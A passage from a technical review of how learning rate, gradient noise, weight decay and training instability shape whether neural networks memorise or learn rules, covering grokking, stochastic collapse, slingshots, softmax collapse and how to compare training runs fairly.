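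These measures can disagree. Harwani's two hand-built networks, one memorising and one rule-like, show how:

| | Memorising network | Rule-like network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 100 | 4 |
| Training examples that use each unit | 1 | About 25 |
| Share of units active on a training example | 1% | 25% |

The rule-like network has fewer units and uses each one more widely, but in the memorising network a smaller share of the units is active. A fall in the share of active units therefore doesn't show that a network has moved from memorising to learning a rule.

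### The order in which a network learns patterns

A network trained with a large initial learning rate often performs worse at first. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with initial rates of 0.1 and 0.01. The network that started at 0.01 did better on both training and new images until epoch 60, when the learning rate first dropped. After that, the network that started at 0.1 generalised better.

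They suggest that the learning rate changes the order in which a network learns different patterns, and they constructed a data set to prove that this can happen. It contains two kinds of pattern:

- A noisy pattern has many dimensions. A simple linear rule separates the two classes, but random variation hides this rule, so a network needs many examples to learn it well.
- A compact pattern points in one of three nearly identical directions. The middle direction belongs to one class and the outer two to the other. No linear rule can separate them, but a network with a few hidden units can learn them from a small number of examples.

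In a simplified version, 20% of the examples contain only the noisy pattern, 20% only the compact one, and 60% both. With a small learning rate, the network quickly learns the compact pattern. It then gets the examples that contain both right, so they add little to the gradient, and it has to learn the noisy pattern from the 20% of examples that contain only that pattern.

With a large learning rate, noise keeps changing which hidden units are active. The compact pattern needs a precise arrangement of active units, so the network can't learn it yet. It learns the noisy pattern first, from 80% of the examples, and learns the compact one after the learning rate drops.

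Li and colleagues proved that starting with a large learning rate multiplies the test error by √(d/N), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, where d is the number of dimensions and N the number of examples. With 100 examples per dimension, this factor is one tenth. Their proof covers a two-layer network trained with weight decay and with random noise added to the gradient.

They then tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by adding a patch of 7 × 7 pixels to the middle of some images. The patch indicated the class, varied little, and was hard to separate with a linear rule. About 20% of the training images had no patch, 16% showed only a patch, and 64% had both. One network started at a rate of 0.1 and dropped to 0.004 at epoch 30, while another used 0.004 throughout. A third also used 0.004, but with random noise added before each activation function and almost removed after epoch 30. This is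 how accurate the networks were on new images without patches:

| Training images | Small rate | Small rate with noise | Large rate, then small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 without patches | 65% | – | 76% |
| The mixture with patches | 70% | 81% | 88% |
| All 50,000 without patches | 83% | – | 90% |

The network trained with the small rate did only slightly better than one trained without the 64% of images that had both a picture and a patch, so it apparently learned little from the pictures in them. The large-rate network scored only about two points lower than it did when trained on clean images. Adding noise closed about two thirds of the gap between the two networks, so much of the benefit of large steps in this test probably comes from the noise they create.

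The experiment shows that learning order can matter, but not how often it does. Li and colleagues tuned the patch so that networks trained at the two learning rates would treat it differently. The small-rate network learned a shortcut that also works on new images that have a patch, rather than memorising individual images.

### How noise can remove units

Noise can also reduce the number of units a network effectively uses. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, first describe weight settings that SGD cannot leave once it reaches them. If all the weights into and out of a hidden unit are zero, their gradients are also zero with most common activation functions, so the unit stays switched off. If two units in the same layer have identical weights, they get identical updates and remain copies of each other. In both cases, a smaller network could compute the same function.

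SGD can drift towards these settings as well as get stuck in them. When a unit's weights are close to zero, both the gradient and its noise are roughly proportional to the weights, so each step multiplies the weights by a random factor. Suppose the factor is 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Over many steps, the weights almost certainly shrink towards zero even though the average factor is 1.05, because one step of each kind multiplies them by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9.

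If the loss makes a weight grow at a rate μ and the noise has strength ζ, the weight collapses to zero when

ζ²/2 > μ

For SGD, ζ² is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. A large enough learning rate can therefore switch off a unit even though using it would lower the training loss.

Chen and colleagues analysed this in a two-layer network without activation functions, trained on noisy answers. The training data contain patterns of different strengths, and the weakest are mostly noise. The network fails to learn any pattern whose strength is below ησ²/2, where η is the learning rate and σ is the size of the gradient noise. With σ² = 4, the threshold is 0.2 at η = 0.1 and 0.02 at η = 0.01.

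A pattern of strength 0.1 therefore collapses at the larger rate and starts to grow when the rate drops to 0.01. A longer first stage leaves the pattern's weights closer to zero when they start to grow, so the network is less likely to learn the pattern before training ends. This could explain why staying at a large learning rate helps even after the training loss has stopped falling.

To look for collapse in real networks, Chen and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a similar image set with 100 classes. They ignored units whose weights were less than a tenth of the largest in their layer, and counted two units as copies if their weights differed by less than about a tenth of their size. Larger learning rates usually left fewer independent units.

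Another experiment varied how long networks trained at a learning rate of 0.1 before the rate dropped to 0.01. Training loss and test accuracy had both levelled off by step 10,000, but networks that stayed at 0.1 for longer had fewer independent units when the rate dropped and higher test accuracy afterwards. These results are averages of eight runs.

The results only partly agree with the theory. If noise alone caused the collapse, smaller batches should have the same effect as larger learning rates, but changing the batch size had a much less regular effect. And although collapse and accuracy increased together, the experiment did not test whether preventing collapse would remove the gain in accuracy.

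### Sparse features need the noise to last

The noise in SGD normally fades as a network fits its training data. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) argue in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* that large steps sustain this noise by making the weights bounce around, which holds the training loss roughly constant above zero. The gradients from different examples still point in different directions, and the resulting noise slowly changes the features while the loss hardly changes.

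The effect is easiest to follow in a linear model where the coefficient of each input is a product uᵢvᵢ. The noise in uᵢ is proportional to vᵢ, and the noise in vᵢ is proportional to uᵢ, so a product that the task doesn't need tends to shrink, much like a unit in Chen and colleagues' theory. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained such a model on 80 examples with 200 inputs, only 20 of which affected the answer. They compared a small learning rate with a large one that they lowered after 10%, 30% or 50% of training. Staying at the large rate longer gave a sparser model and a lower test loss.

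In this model, full-batch gradient descent, which has no noise, generally didn't find the sparsest solution even with a large learning rate. SGD with small steps didn't either. *Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (2023) argues that noise is not sufficient to explain good training, and that a large learning rate has benefits even without noise. Both results can hold if large steps help in more than one way.

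Andriushchenko and colleagues trained DenseNets, a type of deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet with no weight decay. They measured the average share of units in a layer that were active on a training image, counting units as one if their activity had a correlation of at least 0.95. In layers near the end of the network, the share was typically 50–60% with small learning rates and 10–20% with larger ones. In their basic set-up on CIFAR-100, the test error was 60% with a small rate and 35% with a large one.

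A smaller experiment makes it less likely that unequal training progress explains the difference. A network with ten units in each hidden layer learned from only 50 examples to imitate a network with two. All runs ended with a training loss of 0.001, but those that had trained longer at a large learning rate had a lower test loss and sparser features.

In another small network, fitted to 12 points, the rank fell because units stopped responding to the training inputs, although their weights did not go to zero. Counting units with tiny weights would not have revealed this. With still larger steps, the network became too simple to fit all 12 points. Andriushchenko and colleagues leave open whether sparser features cause the lower test error on natural images or only accompany it.

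### Which large rates help

In *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) asked how large the initial learning rate should be. Most of their experiments used a ResNet-18 whose weights were all scale-invariant, and they kept the total length of the weights fixed during training, which also fixed the effective learning rate of the network as a whole. They trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at one rate, then either continued at a small rate or averaged the weights from several later points in the run.

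The outcome depended on how the initial rate compared with the convergence threshold, the highest rate at which the network could still fit its training data:

| Initial rate | First stage | After switching to a small rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | The network fits its training data | Little or no improvement |
| Just above it | The loss levels off above zero | The best test accuracy, whichever small rate follows |
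| Well above it | The loss levels off higher | Lower accuracy, which depends on the small rate |
| Higher still | The network guesses at random | Sometimes useful as a new starting point, but the first stage taught it little |

In the second case, different small rates led to solutions that were close together. The error did not rise along a straight line from one to another, so they seem to lie in a single valley of good solutions. Starting well above the threshold led to solutions that were further apart, and the error often rose between them. Gradually lowering the rate reversed much of this effect, because the network then spent some time just above the threshold. Sadrtdinov and colleagues found broadly the same pattern in an ordinary ResNet-18 trained with momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the training images.

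Another task tested which features the network uses. Each input has 32 numbers in 16 pairs, and any one pair is enough to determine the class. After training, the network was tested on inputs in which only one pair carried information. Networks trained at small learning rates got similar, mediocre results on all the pairs. Networks trained just above the threshold did much better on some pairs than on others, and those trained well above it did badly on all of them. The results are averages over 50 random seeds.

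Feature sparsity peaks at roughly the same learning rates as test accuracy, rather than increasing steadily with the learning rate. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained just above the threshold relied most on medium-sized details, which earlier work had linked to good generalisation.

A network can become sparse in this way without having found a rule. All 16 pairs predict the class equally well, so a network that relies on a few of them ignores valid evidence. It would do worse than a less specialised network if those pairs were missing from new data. Sadrtdinov and colleagues also warn that a feature useful in training may be misleading elsewhere.

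Results on merging point to a similar limit. To merge two networks, researchers average their weights to make a single network. In *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025) merged pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 at the same learning rate. The merged network was a median of 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a single one at a learning rate of 0.2, and 0.2 points more accurate at 0.01. The comparison includes single networks with similar accuracy, about 75%, all with a training loss close to zero. Merging failed at much larger learning rates.

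The learning rate alone did not predict how well networks merged. With batches of 16 images, raising it made merging less effective, while with batches of 128 or 256 it helped. The results lined up much better when Zhang and colleagues combined learning rate η, batch size B and momentum m into one noise scale:

η / (B(1 − m))

With momentum of 0.9, a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 128 give the same noise scale (about 0.008) as a learning rate of 0.0125 and a batch size of 16. Merging worked best at an intermediate noise scale.

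Stronger weight decay also helped, again up to a limit. In networks with normalisation layers trained on Tiny ImageNet, the median gain was 1.2 points at a weight decay of 0.0005 and 0.5 points at other values. In a simple network without normalisation layers, weight decay made no clear difference. This fits the idea that weight decay acts here through the effective learning rate. The merging results show that training settings affect how solutions relate to each other, but they don't measure how many features each network uses or whether it has learned a rule.

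### Shortcuts and their exceptions

A better test of rule learning is to give a network a shortcut that works on most training examples but fails on new ones. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) did this with several data sets in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. In Colored MNIST, for example, the network has to recognise a handwritten digit, and the digit's colour indicates the correct answer in 97.5% of the training images. In the test images, colour is unrelated to the digit, so a network that relies on colour does badly.

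The networks trained at a constant learning rate with no weight decay until they got every training example right, so they had to either memorise the exceptions or learn to recognise shapes. Across the data sets and several types of network, larger learning rates led to higher accuracy on the test images without the shortcut. Barsbey and colleagues also found that individual units responded more strongly to the true class at larger rates.

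Networks trained at larger learning rates were also easier to prune. Barsbey and colleagues measured this by removing between 10% and 90% of the units and dividing the accuracy that remained at each level by the original accuracy. Large learning rates improved prunability and test accuracy together at least as well as changing the batch size, momentum or weight penalties, or using sharpness-aware minimisation. Adding weight penalties to large learning rates could improve the results further.

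Their explanation is that large learning rates make the network's mistakes more confident. At any rate, the network learns the easy shortcut first, so it gets the ordinary examples right and the exceptions wrong. Large steps then make the weights and the outputs grow quickly. Suppose that there are two classes, one training example in 40 is an exception, and the network scores the shortcut's answer higher than the other by a certain lead:

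| Lead | Loss on an ordinary example | Loss on an exception | Exceptions' share of the total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 95% |

With a lead of 5, nearly all the loss comes from the exceptions, so training puts strong pressure on the network to stop using the shortcut. With small steps, this pressure is weaker, and the network can keep the shortcut while it memorises the exceptions. In the experiments, networks did better in the test if exceptions had made up a larger share of their loss at some point. This supports the explanation, but the share of the loss and the learning rate changed together, so it doesn't prove that the learning rate affects test results by changing that share.

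The mechanism differs from the one Li and colleagues describe. Their large-rate network did not use the patch at first because the patch was hard to fit, while Barsbey and colleagues' networks learned an easy shortcut and later stopped using it. A large learning rate may therefore delay the learning of a shortcut or help remove it, depending on how hard the shortcut is to learn.

Barsbey and colleagues also found that, at larger learning rates, a transformer trained on photos of faces relied less on shortcuts, and networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet focused less on image backgrounds. They stopped increasing the learning rate when any run diverged or lost more than 25% in test accuracy, so the trend applies only to rates at which training still works. It also doesn't hold for every kind of new data. Larger rates worsened CLIP's performance on unusual images and the predictions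 of Kamber and Parhi's recurrent networks on long sequences.

### Does noise disturb memorising more than the rule?

Modular addition allows a cleaner comparison between memorising and rule learning, but some of the most relevant observations are informal. In *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a discussion with Kaarel, Dmitry Vaintrob describes experiments he ran on this task with Nina Rimsky. He says that small learning rates did significantly worse, even with more epochs to compensate, and that the networks were more likely to get stuck memorising. With rates of 0.1 or more, some networks learned the rule immediately. The best rate was intermediate and depended on the network and the size of the prime.

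His preferred explanation is that noise disturbs memorising solutions more than rule-like ones. In a memorising network, a step that improves the answer to 3 + 8 may damage the stored answer to 20 + 5. In a network that uses the rule, both examples push the same weights in similar directions. The gradients therefore vary less between mini-batches, and large steps are less likely to move the network away from the solution.

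Vaintrob is unsure about this explanation. He says the gradients in the small-rate runs may just be so small that learning the rule would take an enormous amount of time, in which case the runs are not stuck. The discussion also gives no number of runs or success rates, so it is weak evidence of the effect's size.

More controlled experiments support parts of the account. Lyle and colleagues' networks generalised only after a large enough increase in the learning rate. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, most cuts in the learning rate delayed generalisation by more than the product law predicts. An experimenter who lengthened training only in proportion to these cuts would have ended the runs while the networks were still memorising, even though they would later have learned the rule.

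The evidence that noise is the cause is weaker. Kataria's networks also generalised sooner at larger learning rates, even though they trained on the full batch and so had no mini-batch noise. In the toy model that Liu and colleagues used to map the learning phases, smaller, noisier batches delayed generalisation.

### The same rule in small and large circuits

A network can also learn the rule without concentrating it in a few units. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 with different learning rules. They define a learning rule as the optimizer together with the method for calculating each unit's learning signal. All the learning rules that led to grokking produced the same algorithm, which turns numbers into angles and adds them, but the circuit, the set of units that carries out the algorithm, varied greatly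 in size.

They measured circuit size by the weights that lead out of each unit. If these have sizes a₁, a₂ and so on, the effective number of units is

(a₁ + a₂ + …)² / (a₁² + a₂² + …)

Four units with outgoing weights of size 1, 1, 1 and 1 count as four units, while four units with sizes 3, 1, 0 and 0 count as (3 + 1)²/(3² + 1²) = 16/10 = 1.6.

With Adam and coupled weight decay, the first hidden layer effectively used about 154 of its 256 units. Some units received gradients too small to balance the weight decay, and about 84 ended up nearly unused. Sager and colleagues then rescaled each unit's gradient in that layer to the same size, keeping its direction, and the effective number of units rose to about 254. Training loss and total weight size changed by at most a few percent, but test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

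The circuit can also change size after the network has learned the rule. Sager and colleagues copied trained networks at epoch 20,000 and switched each copy to the other method. The small circuit spread out and the large one became more concentrated, while test accuracy stayed above 95%.

Compactness and rule learning are therefore separate properties, even though they often appear together. In the standard networks, nearly all units took part when the network first fitted its training data, but the effective number had fallen to between 59% and 67% of the layer by the time test accuracy reached 95%. The networks with equal gradients learned the rule without concentrating the circuit, so concentration is not necessary for moving from memorising to the rule, although the standard runs alone might suggest that it is.

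The result also suggests that the efficiency argument for weight decay gives little reason to expect a compact circuit, because that argument compares the total size of the weights, and spreading the rule over almost the whole layer barely changed this total. The smaller circuit was easier to prune and adapted to subtraction about twice as fast, but the larger one was more robust when Sager and colleagues deleted units at random.

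## Instability and the problem of a fair comparison

The claim's fourth premise is that a difference in outcome between runs shows which solution a setting favours. Large learning rates make this hard to establish because they change both how fast training goes and how often it fails.

### Four kinds of unsteady training

"Instability" can mean at least four things:

| Behaviour | What the training loss does | Example |
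|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | Rises on many steps but falls overall | A run at the edge of stability |
| Spike with recovery | Jumps well above its recent level, then falls again | The catapult at the start of training |
| Stalled training | Stops falling, either at a high value or close to zero | A network that only guesses |
| Divergence | Grows without limit | A parabola with curvature above 2/η |

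Oscillation is useful if it leads to a better solution, but the loss curve alone doesn't show whether it does. In Kamber and Parhi's recurrent networks, oscillation led to flatter solutions that did worse on long sequences. A stalled run can distort a comparison more than a diverged one, which is easy to spot. The stalled run has a finite loss and may have very low sharpness, so it is easy to mistake for a finished run.

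### Flat networks that only guess

Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Flatland*, looked for the largest steps that still let gradient descent converge. Their method has no fixed learning rate and chooses a new step size η at every update. A step is acceptable if

L(θ − ηg) ≤ R − cη‖g‖²

where c is 0.0001 and R is a weighted average of the current and earlier losses. R can be higher than the current loss, so the loss may rise for a while. If a step passes the test, the method keeps doubling it until it fails. If it fails, the method keeps halving it until it passes.

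They used this method to train image classifiers on about 5,000 images with full-batch gradient descent and squared error. The loss oscillated from the start, and in many runs the sharpness fell to exactly 2/K, where K is the number of classes (0.2 for ten classes).

Galli and colleagues proved that the sharpness can't go below 2/K, where K is the number of outputs. The last layer of these networks adds a trainable number, called a bias, to each output. Changing a bias shifts that output by the same amount for every image. The loss averages the squared errors over the K outputs, so its curvature for each bias is 2/K, whatever the other weights are, and the sharpness must be at least that.

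The other weights in the last layer multiply the activity of the hidden units. If those units all output zero, the curvature for these weights becomes zero and only that for the biases remains. The network then gives the same outputs for every image. With ten equally common classes, the best it can do is output 0.1 for each class, which gives a loss of 0.09 and an accuracy of 10%.

Some runs got stuck with more than 95% of the unit outputs in at least one layer close to zero. Hardly any gradient reached the hidden layers, so they could not learn useful features. The Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so these points were saddles, from which the loss can still fall in some directions. The share of active units doesn't distinguish these runs from the successful ones, which also had very many silent units. By that measure, the stuck networks would look like extreme examples of sparse features.

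The failed runs reached 2/K within about 100 updates. The successful ones took more than 1,000 updates to come close to it in the main example, and stayed slightly above it. Galli and colleagues therefore kept the step size below K. Under the usual stability limit of 2/η, a step size of K leaves only the flattest possible points stable, while smaller steps allow slightly sharper ones. The cap turned failed runs into successful ones, often with better test accuracy than a rival method that sets the step size from the measured curvature.

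Another test used ordinary gradient descent on CIFAR-100. One run raised its learning rate to 125 and then lowered it to 90, while the other rose only to 90. Both then stayed at 90. The run that peaked at 125 reached the flat region within 50 updates and ended with a higher training loss and lower test accuracy. This is a single pair of runs, but it shows that briefly using too high a learning rate early on can do lasting harm, and that the final learning rate doesn't fully describe a run.

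These failures don't show that flatness itself is harmful, because the stuck networks had not fitted their training data. Galli and colleagues warn against comparing the flatness of networks with unequal training loss. One of their experiments with cross-entropy loss, using a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, is harder to dismiss because their large steps gave both the lowest sharpness and the lowest training loss, yet the rival method was about 5 to 10 percentage points more accurate on test images. They suggest that 5,000 training images may be too few for this task.

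A similar pattern appears in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, which measures sharpness relative to the Fisher information. The learning-rate comparison used SGD with batches of 128, with one run per setting:

| Learning rate | CIFAR-10 sharpness | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | MNIST sharpness | MNIST test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,176,416 | 71.7% | 73,102 | 96.8% |
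| 0.01 | 386,314 | 80.7% | 7,629 | 98.1% |
| 0.05 | 148,640 | 74.8% | 168 | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 95,287 | 60.9% | 3,668 | 97.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the highest learning rate gave the lowest sharpness and the lowest accuracy. The paper attributes this to a failure to converge within the 30 epochs of training. This is plausible, but the comparison lists no training losses, so readers can't tell whether the run had not converged or had converged but generalised badly. On MNIST, sharpness and test error were both lowest at a learning rate of 0.05.

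### The slingshot

Instability can also appear long after a network has fitted its training data. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, studied it in the set-up that Power and colleagues had used for grokking. They trained a small transformer on modular division using Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 and no weight decay. It fitted the training data within about 300 steps, but validation accuracy only began to improve after 100,000. Meanwhile, training went through a repeating cycle:

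1. The weights of the last layer grow quickly. The loss is tiny, and the network's features hardly change.
2. The training loss spikes, and the network gets some training examples wrong.
3. The last layer stops growing, and the features change rapidly.
4. The loss settles, and the last layer starts to grow again.

Thilak and colleagues call this cycle a slingshot. They saw it with Adam, AdamW and the related optimizer RMSProp, but not with SGD. Without weight decay or other regularisation, grokking almost always began together with a slingshot.

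They suspect the cause is how these optimizers rescale small gradients. In a simplified version of Adam, each step is ηg/(|g| + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Close to a minimum, g is much smaller than ε, so the step is about (η/ε)g. This is gradient descent with a learning rate of η/ε, which is stable only if the curvature is below 2ε/η. With η = 0.001, this limit is 0.00002 for the usual ε of 10⁻⁸ and 0.02 for an ε of 10⁻⁵.

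A larger ε should therefore prevent slingshots, and it did. It also prevented grokking. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the network had not generalised after 500,000 updates. Smaller values led to more slingshots and earlier generalisation.

Changing ε also changes how fast the network learns, so this result doesn't by itself show that slingshots cause grokking. For a gradient of 10⁻⁷, the simplified formula gives a step of 0.91η with ε = 10⁻⁸ but only 0.01η with ε = 10⁻⁵. The network with the larger ε may have failed to generalise because its weights were barely changing.

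Other results in the same paper suggest that slingshots are not necessary for generalisation. With suitable weight decay, the network generalised about as well and much sooner, without a clear slingshot. Fixing the length of the last layer's weights and inputs gave stable training and similar generalisation. Slingshots are not sufficient either, since some networks had them and never grokked. In image transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the best test accuracy usually came after the first slingshot, but those networks had also trained for longer by then.

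### When rounding errors stop a run

Some networks that appear to have settled into memorising their training data have stopped learning because of numerical errors in the computer's arithmetic. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues traced this failure to softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025).

Once a network fits its training data, scaling up all its scores still lowers the cross-entropy loss. Prieto and colleagues found that training updates soon pointed largely in this direction, especially in the output layer.

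If there are two possible answers and the right one scores m higher, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). With 32-bit numbers, 1 + e⁻ᵐ rounds to exactly 1 once m is above about 17. The computed loss is then zero, and so is the gradient that would raise the right answer's score. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. With 64-bit numbers, it happens once m is above about 37, so higher precision only delays it.

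They trained feed-forward networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. At some training-set sizes, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped when collapse began. Calculating the softmax with 64-bit numbers delayed the collapse and let test accuracy rise further, while with 16-bit numbers collapse came sooner and test accuracy rose less. Because only the number format changed, this is strong evidence that rounding errors ended the improvement. When the networks trained on only 40% of the addition table, collapse came before test accuracy improved at all, even with 64-bit numbers.

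Two other changes let networks generalise without weight decay:

- StableMax replaces the exponential function in softmax with one that grows much more slowly. Networks trained on 40% of the table then grokked, although their weights kept growing. Shrinking weights are therefore not necessary for grokking.
- ⊥Grad removes the part of the gradient that points along the weights, leaving g − (θ·g/‖θ‖²)θ. This prevents the network from simply scaling up its scores. In one test, a transformer reached 100% test accuracy within 400 updates, with no initial phase of memorising.

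StableMax avoids rounding errors, but it also changes the size of the loss. If the right answer scores 10 and the wrong one −10, the ordinary loss is about 0.000000002, while the StableMax loss is about 0.008. The network therefore keeps getting much larger gradients, which could speed up generalisation even on a computer with perfect arithmetic.

Softmax collapse complicates any comparison between training with and without weight decay. A network without weight decay may remain a memoriser because its training has stopped, in which case the comparison doesn't show which solution weight decay favours. Prieto and colleagues argue that weight decay contributes to grokking mainly by preventing rounding errors and the endless scaling of scores, but this can't be the whole explanation. When the training set shrank, Varma and colleagues' networks lost a rule they had already learned, and strong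 weight decay removed memorised wrong answers from Doshi and colleagues' networks. In both cases the network moved to a different solution, which halted training doesn't explain.

### Does instability cause the switch?

Late instability probably accompanies the switch to the rule more often than it causes it. Pracher and colleagues' networks grokked with plain full-batch gradient descent, and Thilak and colleagues never saw a slingshot with SGD. Weight decay and ⊥Grad also lead to generalisation without a slingshot.

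A slingshot may still help when nothing else keeps the scores from growing. Prieto and colleagues suggest that slingshots can prevent complete softmax collapse. The spike makes the network misclassify some training examples, which would then produce useful gradients again. They also note that Nanda and colleagues attributed slingshots to a very similar numerical problem. If that explanation is right, rounding errors may cause the instability that restarts learning.

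Instability can also undo generalisation. In *NeuralGrok*, transformers trained with weight decay reached almost 100% test accuracy on modular arithmetic, but their accuracy then kept swinging between that level and less than 5%. A single test at the end of an unstable run could therefore give almost any result. Rescaling every gradient to the same length largely removed the swings on modular addition. It also let a network learn a harder task, with five numbers instead of two, that it had failed to learn with ordinary training.

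These findings concern instability after the network has fitted the training data. They don't rule out a causal role for large steps early in training, when a catapult or mini-batch noise can move the network to a different region of parameter space.

### Spikes in language-model training

Two language-model results described earlier suggest opposite effects of weight decay on training stability. Li, Zhou and Xu reduced loss spikes by switching off part of the weight decay, while D'Angelo and colleagues' 16-bit training runs diverged without weight decay.

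Weight decay can therefore make training less stable by raising the effective learning rate, or more stable by preventing numerical problems. A learning-rate sweep with one weight decay and one number format isn't enough to determine whether the effective learning rate or numerical problems limit the highest usable rate. These experiments mainly measured stability and loss, so they give no reason to think that spikes make a language model more rule-like.

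### What makes a comparison unfair

The most common problem is that runs stopped at the same step may have made unequal progress. For example, if two runs with λ = 0.1 both stop after 10,000 steps, the accumulated decay is 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10 at η = 0.01, but only 1 at η = 0.001. A weight that receives no gradient keeps about 0.005% of its size in the faster run and 37% in the slower one. If this network generalises at an accumulated decay of 3, the faster run gets there at step 3,000 and the slower one at step 30,000. At step 10,000 the slower run therefore looks as if it has only memorised, although it would reach the same solution with more training.

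There are two ways to give the slower run the same accumulated decay:

| Run | η | λ | Steps | ηλ × steps | η × steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster run | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Slower run | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 1 | 10 |
| Slower run, trained for longer | 0.001 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Slower run, stronger weight decay | 0.001 | 1 | 10,000 | 10 | 10 |

When the learning rate is cut tenfold, an experimenter can compensate by training ten times longer or making weight decay ten times stronger. Training longer is usually the better test because it leaves the penalty on large weights unchanged. Stronger weight decay makes that penalty ten times as heavy, which may change the best solution. In a network with normalisation layers, however, each later training step rotates the weights by about √(2ηλ) radians, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. Only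 stronger weight decay keeps this angle the same as in the faster run. Running both versions shows whether the choice matters.

Leaving out failed runs can reverse a result. Manir and Rupa report every seed in their comparison of network depths but calculate the mean delay only from runs that generalised:

| | Two layers | Eight layers |
|---|---|---|
| Delays of the runs that generalised (steps) | 20,000, 26,000, 32,000, 210,000 | 24,000, 28,000, 48,000 |
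| Runs that had not generalised by step 400,000 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Mean delay without the failed runs | 72,000 | 33,333 |
| Median delay with failed runs counted as the slowest | 32,000 | 48,000 |

The eight-layer networks look more than twice as fast by the mean, although more of them failed, but they are slower by the median of all five runs. The same thing can happen in a learning-rate sweep if the runs that diverge are those with high rates, as in Kataria's study.

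Using only a few runs can also make a comparison misleading. Manir and Rupa chose λ = 5 for their transformer because three runs at that value had a mean delay of 24,000 steps, the shortest of any value they tried. When they trained five networks at λ = 5, the mean delay was 50,800 steps, the same as in five earlier runs at λ = 1.

Many experiments lower the learning rate towards the end of training. Accumulated decay is then λ times the sum of the learning rates over all steps. With λ = 0.1, a run that spends 5,000 steps at η = 0.01 and 5,000 at 0.001 accumulates 5.5, compared with 10 if the rate stays at 0.01 throughout. Lowering the rate also reduces noise and can quickly improve accuracy. In Li, Wei and Ma's experiment, the network with the large initial rate did worse until the rate dropped, so stopping before the drop would have reversed the result.

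When the number of epochs is fixed, changing the batch size changes the number of updates as well as the noise. The Fisher-geometry study also compared batch sizes, training for 30 epochs each time. On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this meant about 47,000 updates with batches of 32 and 2,900 with batches of 512. Accuracy was highest with batches of 128, at 80.3%, compared with 77.3% for 32 and 76.6% for 512. The paper attributes the result for small batches to noise that prevented convergence and the result for large batches to sharp minima. But the large-batch networks also made far fewer updates, which may have contributed to their lower accuracy.

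Results are also hard to compare when layers have separate learning rates. In Liu and colleagues' toy model, one experimenter could raise the learning rate for the embeddings and another the rate for the decoder, and they could reach opposite conclusions about the effect of "a larger learning rate".

Galli and colleagues point out that a "large" learning rate has no fixed meaning. They call steps large when they regularly exceed the local stability limit. Lewkowycz and colleagues compare the rate with the curvature at the start of training, and Sadrtdinov and colleagues compare it with the highest rate at which the network can still fit its data. Elsewhere, "large" may just mean the highest value someone tried. Learning rates from different studies are not comparable either. A rate of 90 worked in the *Flatland* warm-up test, while 0.1 was too high for the small CIFAR-10 network in the Fisher-geometry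 study. Part of such a gap can come from how the loss is defined. If Galli and colleagues had summed the squared errors over the K outputs instead of averaging them, the lowest possible sharpness would be 2 and the cap on the step size would be 1.

### Separating selection from speed

Several kinds of comparison can help show whether a setting changes the solution or only the time it takes to get there:

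| Comparison | Studies that use it or come close |
|---|---|
| Equal training loss | Kamber and Parhi; the small imitation experiment by Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues. Kaur and colleagues match training accuracy instead. |
| Equal accumulated decay | D'Angelo and colleagues compare settings with the same ηλ. Lewkowycz and colleagues match learning rate times steps, which has the same effect if λ is fixed. |
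| Training to convergence | Kamber and Parhi; Varma and colleagues, who trained until accuracy stopped changing. |
| Changing the rate in a network that has memorised | Lyle and colleagues |
| Reporting every run | Manir and Rupa for their main comparisons. Kataria counts the runs that diverged or had not generalised. |

Comparing networks at equal training loss is less informative with cross-entropy, because a network can lower its loss just by becoming more confident. The result can also depend on the loss level chosen. Dangol (2026), in *Untrainable elements determine what physical learning remembers*, compared learning rules for circuits of adjustable resistors at equal training loss and found that the rules' ranking changed with the level. The same problem could also arise in neural networks, so it is safer to compare them at several levels.

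Training to convergence works best with squared error or weight decay, because cross-entropy training without weight decay may never converge. Softmax collapse can then make a run look converged when it has only stopped because of limited numerical precision.

A simpler control is to give the slower run more time. Vaintrob trained his runs with a small learning rate for more epochs, but his evidence is informal. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, the networks eventually generalised after the cuts in learning rate, so the extra delay shows that the cuts affected speed, not the final solution.

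Lyle and colleagues came closest to testing the learning rate directly. In their experiment, a memorising network generalised when the rate was raised to 0.01, but not when it was raised to 0.001. However, plain gradient descent needs about ten times as many steps at 0.001 to move as far as it does at 0.01, so the two outcomes only differ meaningfully if the run at 0.001 gets those extra steps and still fails to generalise.

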